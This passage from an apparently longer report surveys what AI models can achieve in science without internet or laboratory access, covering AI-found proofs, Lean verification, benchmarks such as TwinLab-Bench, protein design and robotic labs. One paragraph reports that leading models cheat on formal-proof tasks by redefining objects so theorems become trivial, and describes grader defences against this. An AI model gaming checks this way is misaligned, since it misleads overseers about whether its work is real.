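pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly faster than n itself. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

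The construction starts from the grid, whose points can be treated as complex numbers a + bi, with a and b whole numbers. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, so a good arrangement needs as many such differences as possible. The model replaced the grid with a sequence of more complicated number systems that contain far more numbers of absolute value 1. Known theorems in algebraic number theory guarantee that suitable systems exist.

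*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with the help of OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model without added software for searching through proof strategies, but does not say whether it could run code. Outside mathematicians checked the proof afterwards by reading it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later reported a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two older theorems without proving them.

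A single attempt could work here, when it nearly always failed in AutoformBench, partly because a human reader can repair a slip in notation and carry on. The result was also selected, since OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and this was the success it announced. Bloom explains that people had missed the construction because finding it meant spending a long time trying to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, and also knowing the right part of number theory. Both depend more on patience and memory than on access to the internet or tools.

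Running programs played a much larger part in a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and in August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

Anthropic describes in unusual detail how Claude worked on the zeta function. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and made thousands of numerical checks against zeros that mathematicians had already computed. The staff member contributed little except encouragement.

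Numerical checks of this kind cannot prove a theorem about infinitely many zeros, but they can show in seconds that a proposed inequality fails at a known zero, before anyone spends hours trying to prove it. A table of known zeros fits on a disk. Claude did use the internet to download 54 papers and check that nobody had already published the result, but a recent stored copy of the literature could also have been used for this. Since the result builds closely on earlier papers, Claude may also have consulted some of them while working on it.

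### How reliable the check has to be

The further a model searches, the more reliable its check needs to be. Suppose a fraction p of a model's candidate answers are right, and a check passes every right answer but also passes a wrong one with probability f. Among the answers that pass, the fraction that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If half the candidate answers are right and the check passes 1% of the wrong ones, then 99% of the accepted answers are right. If only one candidate in a thousand is right, about 9% of the answers accepted by the same check are right. A difficult open problem is much more like the second case, because nearly everything the model tries will be wrong. So a check that is good enough for homework can be nearly useless for research, unless a stricter one follows it.

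Other models can also review an argument offline, but they can miss gaps, as *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) shows. Its author had several AI reviews of the proofs, and none found anything wrong with the cases of sizes three and four. The author then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper in Lean, which took eight days of continuous work. By the second day, this had exposed gaps in both cases, which the model repaired. Lean does not accept a proof with a missing step, even one that a reviewer might pass over because it sounds right.

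Even proofs that Lean accepts need further checks. Arnal and colleagues report that many leading models tend to cheat, for example by redefining a mathematical object so that the theorem about it becomes trivial. Their grader therefore copied only the agent's solution files into a fresh workspace, confirmed that the statements and definitions were unchanged, and checked accepted proofs again with an independent program. Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, including the one AutoformBench used, so the second checker was a sensible precaution.

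The invariant subspace problem shows how thorough such checking can be. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample by Claude, with a version in Lean. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files in a separate environment, using a version of Lean newer than the bug, and the proof passed three independent checkers.

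The audit also examined what the formal statement means, which no proof checker can do. It confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces rather than the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians have known of counterexamples since the 1980s. It then removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, and confirmed that the proof no longer worked.

A proof of the wrong statement is useless, and people or a separate review must still ensure that the statement is right. One of the textbooks behind AutoformBench contains a misprinted formula. In the simplest case, it should read min(a, 0) = ½(a − |a|), but the book leaves out the ½. For a = −1, the printed version would equate −1 with −2. Arnal and colleagues corrected the formula before the test. If they had copied it as printed, every agent would have failed regardless of ability. A different misprint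 might have made the theorem trivially true, and Lean would then have certified a proof of a theorem that nobody intended to test.

### Software and its limits

Software suits closed work well because the computer that holds the product can also test it. To test a file-compression program, for example, the sandbox can compress a thousand files, restore them, confirm that every byte matches, and measure the time taken and the space saved. A model can try hundreds of designs this way and keep the best one. Much algorithm design works the same way, with the model proposing a procedure and a scoring program measuring how good it is. A program that runs fast on the sandbox's processor may run slower on the customer's, but an organisation can put the customer's type of processor in the closed room.

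The most common obstacle is a missing package. Modern programs rely on libraries that other people maintain, and they won't run if those libraries aren't on the disk. The simple remedy is to copy a whole package collection in advance. Agents can also write much of what is missing. In Astra's successful AutoformBench solutions, 94% of the code that the proofs depended on was in supporting definitions and lemmas that Astra had added, not in the target proofs. A much larger example is Anthropic's Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic puts at 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. To divide up the work, Anthropic kept a map of the theorem statements, which the agents used to choose what to prove next and to find results they could reuse.

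Rebuilding everything takes time and money, though, and people may not want to maintain code even if it works. Arnal and colleagues warn that an accepted proof may not be organised well enough to include in Mathlib. The Lean project's own leaderboard for AI systems likewise accepts any correct solution, however hard it is to read or reuse.

Outside services are harder to copy than packages. A shop's website has to connect to a bank's payment system, which a closed sandbox doesn't contain. Programmers already write stand-ins that return the replies described in the bank's documentation. These catch mistakes in the website's code, but not mistakes in the documentation or recent changes to the bank's system. Someone therefore has to test the finished website against the real service, which may reveal a few faults for the model to fix. This is slower than testing online, but it takes only a handful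 of exchanges at the end of a project, far fewer than fifty per theorem.

Tests can also miss what users want. A booking site might pass every test its developers wrote and still confuse half the people who try to cancel a reservation. A model working only from the tests would have no sign that anything was wrong, and more attempts would not help, because the same incomplete tests would be used to check each one. The developers have to watch some customers use the site and turn what they learn into new tests.

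The same applies to simulations. Another physics problem in TheoPhysEval is to work out how small disturbances develop in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. An agent can do this by solving the equations of fluid motion numerically, because physicists trust those equations for ordinary fluids. But programs that estimate how tightly a drug molecule binds to a protein rely on much rougher approximations. An agent that uses one to screen a million molecules will tend to pick those whose binding the program overestimates most, and nothing on the computer could reveal this.

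## Why some questions need new measurements

A drug-screening program can't reveal its own errors, so someone has to make some of its top candidates and measure how well they bind. The same problem arises whenever two explanations fit all the data recorded so far. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which explanation is true.

In Victorian London, for example, the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths and found that they rose sharply on low ground (Djajadikerta, *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*). Farr blamed foul air, which he thought collected there. But the low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames, so dirty water would have produced the same pattern. A better analysis of deaths by elevation could have predicted the next outbreak more accurately without showing whether air or water was to blame. Finding the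 cause required comparing houses with the same air but different water. John Snow did this in the 1850s, in streets where two companies supplied neighbouring houses from different stretches of the river. The death records already existed, but Snow had to go from door to door to find out which company supplied each house.

### Two explanations and one test

A small calculation shows why more thought doesn't help in such a case. Suppose the drug team adds its compound to a dish of cells, and the signal that tracks the target protein's activity drops. The compound may be blocking the protein (call this B). Or it may be killing the cells, which also lowers the signal (call this K). The team considers B and K equally likely beforehand, and each would produce a drop like this one 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability of B after the drop, D:

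P(B | D) = P(D | B)P(B) / [P(D | B)P(B) + P(D | K)P(K)]

= (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The test leaves the team's estimate at 50%, because both explanations predict the same drop. Repeating the test a hundred times, or giving the numbers to a far more intelligent model, wouldn't change that.

Now suppose the team counts the living cells. If the compound only blocks the protein, the cells survive with probability 95%. If it is a poison, they survive with probability 10%. When the cells survive, the probability of B rises to

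(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.90,

and when they die it falls to 0.05. One cheap measurement does what no amount of reasoning about the first test could do, because the two explanations disagree about its result.

Intelligence still matters a great deal here. A model might remember that similar compounds tend to kill cells and start with a 20% probability for B, in which case surviving cells would raise it only to 70%. It might notice that a colleague counted the cells last year and the result is already on the disk. Or it might think of a third explanation, such as the compound absorbing the light the instrument measures. That would lower the signal without killing the cells, so a cell count couldn't distinguish it from B and the team would need a different test. A model can choose the right test largely by reasoning, but getting the result requires a measurement.

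A test is also worth running only if the result could change what the team does. If the compound costs too much to manufacture, the team has no reason to test how it works.

Sometimes no available test can distinguish between two theories. In the early twentieth century, Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein could both explain why experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. As Djajadikerta notes, the two theories initially fitted the known data about equally well, and Einstein's won out because it was simpler and more fruitful. In Bayesian terms, simplicity affects the probabilities a scientist starts with. An isolated model can weigh simplicity as well as a connected one can, and a laboratory would not have helped either model much in a case like this.

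### Experiments in simulated laboratories

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tests whether AI systems can choose informative experiments and how well they do without any. Its 52 tasks are built from the records of real laboratories, including notebooks, raw instrument files and published papers. Each task starts at a point in a laboratory's work, and the agent gets what the scientists had at that point but not what they found out later. In one task, the agent takes over a radiocarbon laboratory in 2002 and has to explain why its dates for old bones come out too old.

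The agent describes the experiments it wants in ordinary language, including the samples, settings and number of repeats. A second AI system stands in for the laboratory and looks up what the real laboratory measured under those conditions. If nobody tested those conditions, it runs a program fitted to that laboratory's data. Every request uses part of a budget, which might be counted in laboratory days or in wells (the small cups on a test plate). The agent can also run code and search the web, although Wan and Zhu block the source that contains the answer. Reports are scored from 0 to 100, and a report that misses any essential point gets 0.

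Claude Fable 5.2 did best with an average of 45.0, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. Wan and Zhu also replayed a successful series of experiments from each laboratory's record, and these averaged 97.8. The tasks can therefore be solved within the simulation, but 97.8 isn't a fair estimate of how a human scientist would do, since the replayed series benefit from hindsight.

Wan and Zhu tested how much depended on the experiments by cutting the budget to zero for the 33 tasks whose decisive data were missing from the starting files. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash each tried all 33 and passed none. With its normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed 6 of them, and 28 were solved by at least one of the agents.

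The zeros are partly due to the scoring, but mostly the models did not produce the right answer. Graders look for evidence that the agent collected during the run, so an agent that guessed correctly could still fail for not having checked its answer. Wan and Zhu also asked Opus 5.5 for its most likely answer to each of the 52 tasks without any tools, and graded only the answer. The model worked out the answer to 2 tasks and did not recall the published conclusion for any of them.

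Wan and Zhu ran the kind of test I find most convincing, in which the starting files stay the same but the truth changes.

Eleven cases had a second version with identical files but a different cause, also known from the literature, hidden in the simulated laboratory. An agent that relied only on the files would have to give the same answer in both versions, so it would be wrong in at least one. In eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new cause because it had run experiments and believed the results.

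Eleven of the 52 tasks offered no experiments, and the agent had to find the answer in raw records that the laboratory already had. An isolated model with a copy of those records would have everything those tasks required.

#### Choosing the wrong experiment

Opus 5.5 could run experiments, but it still scored zero on 16 of the 33 tasks that needed them. Wan and Zhu trace 12 of these failures to poor experimental decisions. In seven, the agent accepted an explanation without testing it against the alternatives. In four, it chose a procedure based on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material too soon. The other four failures came from misreading or misreporting results.

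In one task, a test for glycogen, a stored sugar, in oyster tissue gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, found nothing wrong and blamed the calibration. It never tested the step that transfers one microlitre of sample, which was delivering only about 70% of the intended amount. The drug team made the same mistake when it settled on B without counting the cells.

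On tasks with a budget for experiments, better judgement would probably have helped Opus 5.5 more than a bigger laboratory. It failed 21 times on these tasks, and in only eight of those failures had it used at least 90% of the budget. Wan and Zhu reran those eight with twice the budget, and two passed. Three of the other six used less than 70% of the larger budget.

TwinLab-Bench can't show how much of science depends on new experiments, because Wan and Zhu chose problems that call for experimental judgement. The laboratory is also a simulation. About 76% of the readings came from the real records or from programs calibrated on them. When the programs predicted real measurements that the researchers had withheld, their typical error was below 3%. But such a simulation is reliable only for experiments close to those the real laboratory ran. It can't produce a phenomenon that nobody has seen,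 and it leaves out accidents such as dropped samples.

### How far old data can be stretched

Some people think that a sufficiently intelligent system would need very few observations. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story followed by an argument. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Humanity, whose average IQ is 140 in the story, receives about four million bits and spends ten years studying them. People work out that the pattern may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Over the following decades, they infer much of the physics of the senders' universe from a few more pictures.

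Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used observations far less efficiently than is possible. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's, but the superintelligence would be seriously considering it.

Yudkowsky accepts that one additional bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But 20 perfectly informative bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of about a million equally likely ones, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. He acknowledges that most of them are redundant or irrelevant, but thinks the true limit on what can be inferred from data is still far beyond anything people have achieved.

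titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the apple would not reveal even Newtonian gravity. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The video would fit many other explanations equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To detect the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with heavy balls and shield it from the wind. A thousand more frames of the apple would add almost nothing, because they would contain the same information as the first few.

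Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Yudkowsky claims that the superintelligence would think of the theory, while titotal mainly argues that it could not have good reason to believe it. Both can be right. In the drug example, an AI can come up with the idea that the compound is a poison just by thinking, but the idea becomes probable only after a measurement supports it. titotal also doubts that anyone would bother with general relativity when much simpler theories fit the video, and that point is harder to settle.

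The story itself contains an example of underdetermination. After ten years of study, the best minds on Earth still cannot choose between two theories of the first picture. They settle the matter almost as soon as they see the second.

A real isolated model could have most of published science on its disk, including Cavendish's results and centuries of astronomy. This is unlike the webcam and flickering stars examples, and titotal agrees that no real system would have as little data as the one watching the apple. The dispute matters for questions that published science leaves open. For those, Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to expect a better reasoner to get more out of existing data than people have, but not to expect an answer where the data fit two theories equally well.

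#### Calculating a result instead of measuring it

Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, so a model might try to calculate what an experiment would show, but the obstacle is the amount of computing required. Quantum mechanics describes a group of electrons with a single function of all their positions. With N electrons and a grid of K points in each of three directions, storing that function directly takes K^(3N) numbers. For 28 electrons and a coarse grid of 10 points, that is 10^84, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

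Chemists therefore use approximations. In one common kind, the work grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so if a calculation for 100 electrons takes a minute, one for 1,000 takes about 17 hours and one for 10,000 takes nearly two years. With more accurate methods, the work usually grows even faster. A more intelligent system might find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

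These numbers rule out simulating everything exactly, but not useful prediction. A model may be able to predict the one property that matters without following every electron. But even a perfect calculation needs a correct description of the system. For example, the electrical behaviour of a piece of silicon depends on its impurities, so someone has to measure how much of each impurity that piece contains.

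### AlphaFold and the experiments behind it

Protein structure shows how much prediction can achieve without an exact simulation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades, biologists found these shapes by experiment, for example by crystallising a protein and recording how it scatters X-rays. One structure could take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures from the amino acid sequence nearly as accurately as experiments could determine them.

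AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species, rather than simulating the chain as it folds. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they are probably in contact in the folded protein, since a change in one requires a matching change in the other. A neural network trained on known structures uses clues like these to predict the protein's three-dimensional shape.

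AlphaFold was a major advance, and it came from data that biologists already had. This supports the view that existing records contain a great deal that people haven't discovered. But the training data included roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. An equally well-designed network without those structures would have had far less to learn from. The evidence that AlphaFold worked also came from measurements. In a competition called CASP, the organisers compared predictions with structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published.

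An isolated model with copies of the databases could have done the computational part. In a field with no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, someone would have to create one first.

Djajadikerta argues that learning from existing data is also limited because a system trained to predict tends to stay within the categories people used when they collected the data. In one of his examples, a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems learned to predict the planets' orbits accurately but formed no representation of gravity. Another example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million new crystals in 2023, most of them variations on known types of structure.

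He takes this too far when he argues that a system trained on breeders' records would never discover the gene as a discrete unit of inheritance. Gregor Mendel inferred discrete units from the results of crossing pea plants, without seeing inside a cell. But Mendel chose his crosses carefully, and ordinary breeding records might have been too messy. Finding out that genes are made of DNA took biochemical experiments that no analysis of pea plants could replace. The examples also concern systems trained to make one kind of prediction. A language model that can read across many fields may be better at proposing new categories, though it would still need someone to test them.

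### How many designs to test

Prediction can reduce the number of experiments needed even when it can't replace them. Recent work on protein design lets us estimate by how much.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to attach to particular target proteins. Many medicines work by binding to a target. The model worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialist models then supplied amino acid sequences for the shapes and helped select candidates, which the company Onava made and tested. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11%) bound their targets.

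The model had a much higher success rate on an easier task, redesigning the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) still bound, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report compares the model's 11% success rate for entirely new binders with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design program, but the two figures come from separate experiments and aren't directly comparable.

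If each design has the same chance h of binding, and the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of n designs fail is (1 − h)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h),

rounded up to a whole number. At a hit rate of 11%, the team has to test 26 designs. At 0.1%, a figure chosen only for comparison, it would have to test 2,995. So raising the hit rate from 0.1% to 11% removes more than 99% of the laboratory work, and all of that saving comes from better computation.

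Anthropic's Claude had achieved a higher rate in August 2026 by operating specialist design programs itself. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 27%, with at least one success against 14 of 15 targets. At that rate, 10 designs would be enough. This saved laboratory work but required more computing, which Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, puts at 12,500 hours on H100 chips. Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000. Only the binding tests required a laboratory, and the design programs are openly available, so an isolated cluster could run them too.

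#### When the simple calculation fails

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. The chance of success clearly varies by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, breaks down the 35 successes by target. The table estimates how many designs each target would need, assuming for simplicity that Onava tested the same number, about 64, against each.

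| Target | Designs that bound | Estimated hit rate | Designs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% | 10 |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% | 23 |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | 38 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | 63 |
| TrkA | 1 | 2% | 192 |

A team that relied on the average and tested 26 designs against TrkA would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a binder. The TrkA estimate is based on a single success, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

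Designs for the same target may also fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has the wrong shape for the target, in which case none of its designs will bind, and that 22% will bind if the shape is right. The average hit rate is still 11%, but 26 tests give only about a 50% chance of a success instead of 95%, and testing thousands more designs would hardly raise that chance. The team would do better to ask for designs based on different ideas about how the proteins fit together.

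It can also test in stages and use the first results to choose the next batch. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) sets agents problems of this kind in biology, chemistry and materials science. In one, an agent searching for good nucleases (enzymes that cut DNA or RNA) can test four batches of 96 from a pool of 20,000 candidates, or 1.9% of the pool. It sees the results of each batch before choosing the next. If the early results improve its later choices, its hit rate rises and it needs fewer tests than the formula suggests.

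Better models could greatly reduce the number of designs the team has to test. At a hit rate of 50%, five designs are enough, and at 95% a single design is. But the team can't know that its hit rate is 95% until someone has tested a fair number of the model's designs, and for a medicine nobody would accept a 5% chance that the protein doesn't bind. The protein also has to avoid binding to other proteins, remain stable, have the intended effect on the disease and be safe, and each of these requirements needs its own measurements.

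A list of 26 amino acid sequences fits on one page, as do the results, so a person could easily carry both to and from an isolated model.

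## Running experiments: human hands or direct control of instruments

A scientist or a robot still has to make the 26 proteins on that list and measure whether they bind. The model could direct this work itself or leave it to people.

In the simplest arrangement, the model proposes what to test, what to compare it with and what to measure. A scientist decides whether the experiment is worth the effort, finds substitutes for anything the laboratory doesn't have, runs the experiment and gives the model the data to analyse.

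A model using a robotic laboratory writes an order, such as a file listing what goes into each well of a test plate. Software rejects orders that break its rules, for example by overfilling a well, and turns the rest into instructions for robots. The robots mix, incubate and measure, and the model receives the results as another file. Some companies rent out such laboratories over the internet as "cloud laboratories".

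A model is most closely connected to laboratory instruments when it chooses an action, an instrument carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action, with no person in between. A robot that repeats a fixed recipe doesn't qualify. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which grades chemistry systems by how much they do alone, gives its higher grade only when feedback from the equipment changes the system's decisions.

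Such loops are older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. Its author, Ross King, led the later work on Adam, a robot that studied yeast. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them and updated the probability of each hypothesis. According to *Automating the practice of science*, Adam worked out the function of enzymes that biologists knew were in yeast but couldn't match to a gene.

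Choosing experiments and carrying them out are separate jobs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot may simply dispense what a person has selected, and that a program may select experiments for a person to do by hand. A laboratory can therefore use robots and still keep the model isolated if a person carries the model's instructions to the robots' computer.

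### Proposals that people carried out

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin to find new uses for existing drugs. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The table shows which tasks Robin did and which the researchers did.

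| Step | Robin | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | | Named the disease |
| Choosing the test | Reviewed 151 papers, ranked ten possible mechanisms and picked one | |
| Choosing the drugs | Reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30 candidates | Took the top five |
| Running the test | Wrote an outline | Worked out the details, replaced one material and did the work |
| Analysing the data | Wrote and ran the analysis code | Said what kind of analysis to do, and did their own as a check |
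| Next experiments | Proposed a study of gene activity and a second set of drugs | Ran the study and tested ten of the drugs |

Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear away debris, and measuring this with labelled fragments of the eye's light-sensitive cells. The researchers already had beads that light up once a cell has swallowed them, so they used those instead. One candidate from the first round, the research compound Y-27632, increased the cells' uptake. In the second round, ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, increased it more.

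In the 2025 preprint, Robin's analysis showed that cells treated with ripasudil had 7.5 times the uptake of untreated cells, but the human analysis of the same experiment showed 1.75 times. A later account, *Put the Lab in the Loop*, gives 1.89 for Robin and the same 1.75 for the humans. The drug worked in every analysis, but a team choosing a dose or comparing drugs would also care about the size of the effect.

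Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". This is a slight overstatement, because people chose the disease, changed the test and told Robin which kind of analysis to run. The *Nature* abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), claims full automation only for generating hypotheses and analysing data.

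All of the human contributions would still have been needed if Robin had controlled a robot arm. Having people run the experiments also didn't make the project slow. The team went from the idea for Robin to a submitted paper in two and a half months, including building Robin.

The *Nature* version adds a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that acts through the cells' daily rhythm. Neither drug has been through a trial for this disease. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers acknowledge that the discovery needs more validation and is not a bold leap that would astonish experts. Robin's literature search had found one earlier paper in which Y-27632 improved uptake in weak cells from human donors. Much of Robin's contribution was therefore reading that an isolated model could do with a stored library.

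Google's Co-Scientist, which appeared in *Nature* on the same day, also left the laboratory work to people. (An earlier, unrelated chemistry system called Coscientist did operate equipment.) Co-Scientist uses several copies of Google's Gemini model to generate hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In one project, researchers asked it to suggest existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and concentrations to test on cancer cells. Some of its suggestions, such as binimetinib, already had supporting laboratory evidence, while others, such as KIRA6, were new for this disease.

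Experts then tested selected candidates and combinations on cells in the laboratory, and some were effective. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results show only that the system produced candidates that worked in cells under expert guidance. They don't show that the drugs help patients. Because experts chose which candidates to test, it is also hard to know how good Co-Scientist's full list was. According to Nature Asia, both teams say a scientist would always remain involved.

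### Orders to a robotic laboratory

Robin's researchers tested about fifteen drugs, but some problems need thousands of tests, which makes robots much more useful. One is making proteins without living cells. Biologists mix DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) and many other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to predict which mixture will make the most protein for the least money.

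In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each holding 78 mixtures in four copies along with standards and controls. Software checked the layout, the volumes and whether Ginkgo had the ingredients. Some designs failed the check, so the team asked for twice as many as it needed. The robots prepared the plates that passed, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly a fluorescent test protein glowed.

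In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures, about 200 new ones a day, on more than 580 plates. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 reported for the previous record, and gave a 27% higher yield.

The $698 figure comes from another group's paper, so differences between the two laboratories may explain some of the gain. The winning result also came from small tubes filled by hand. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same mixture yielded 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the previous record's 0.25, while a different mixture reached 0.72. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes such differences mainly to oxygen and mixing. A mixture that does well in the robots' plates may not be the best for tubes, so someone has to repeat the most promising tests in the form that customers will use.

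The project also accidentally tested the effect of giving GPT-5 more access. For the first three rounds, GPT-5 had no internet connection, computer or data analysis software. It received all of these before the fourth round, along with more detailed measurements and the paper describing the previous record. Its results then improved sharply, and it beat the record within two months. But Ginkgo's staff had changed the DNA and improved the lysate at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much the internet contributed. The paper, software and measurements could all have been stored on a computer with no internet connection. Even before seeing the paper, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that were important to the previous record.

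Throughout, Ginkgo's staff still wrote the robots' procedures, prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. GPT-5 wrote in its early notebook entries that copies of the same mixture could differ by more than 40%. The staff found that some ingredients were coming out of solution and that others were hard for the machines to dispense accurately. They changed the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

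A language model doesn't have to stay connected to choose the experiments in this kind of search. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis* (Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues, 2025), an automated pipeline used a statistical method to pick mixtures that were informative and different from one another. ChatGPT-4 wrote the code for the design stage, and nobody had to revise it. An isolated model could write a program like this for people to inspect and install on the laboratory's own computers.

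### Instruments in a loop

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials from powders. Robots mix the powders, bake them in ovens and examine the products with X-rays, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes what to make next. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The robots can't always recover when a rack jams or a powder runs out at night. When they can't, the lab alerts a graduate student, who looks through its cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.

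In 2023, a paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials by itself in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper now carries a correction. The laboratory identifies its products by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Similar arrangements can give very similar patterns, so a program may mistake a known material for a new one. Someone has to check the identification, perhaps with a different kind of measurement, however many experiments the laboratory runs.

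In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) used a language model agent in a Toronto laboratory to look for the best oxidant for making an azo dye. The agent proposed 28 mixtures, which chemists reviewed. Once the mixtures were ready, the agent chose which one to measure next, sent the order to an instrument and interpreted the result.

The agent could not command the instrument directly. A researcher first approved the goal, the measuring method, the mixtures the agent could measure and the number of measurements. Software then checked every order against these limits and confirmed that the sample existed and the instrument was free. It rejected 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one sent before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher,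 submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

The laboratory got usable data from 26 of the 28 mixtures. The agent suspected that the other two had failed because the instrument hadn't drawn up the sample properly. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant, and conventional software produced the same ranking. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a pure sample of the dye later confirmed it. But the laboratory made each mixture only once, so the experiment doesn't show how well the results would repeat.

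It also didn't show whether the agent could reduce the number of measurements needed, because the researcher decided partway through to measure everything. To test this, Liu and colleagues replayed the recorded data and let the agent choose the order. The agent reached the best mixture at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

Controlling machines doesn't require the internet either. ChemAgents, a Chinese system from 2025, divides the work of a robotic chemistry laboratory among several language-model agents. The agents run on an open model installed at the laboratory and draw on a local collection of papers. They aren't isolated in the sense used here, because they control robots.

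Connecting a model to instruments is also getting easier. Zhu and Cai describe a preview of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, published in August 2026, which gives agents a common way to find and operate different devices. They conclude from the research up to then that self-driving laboratories work within set limits but have not been shown to run reliably without supervision in less controlled conditions.

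### How much time a direct connection saves

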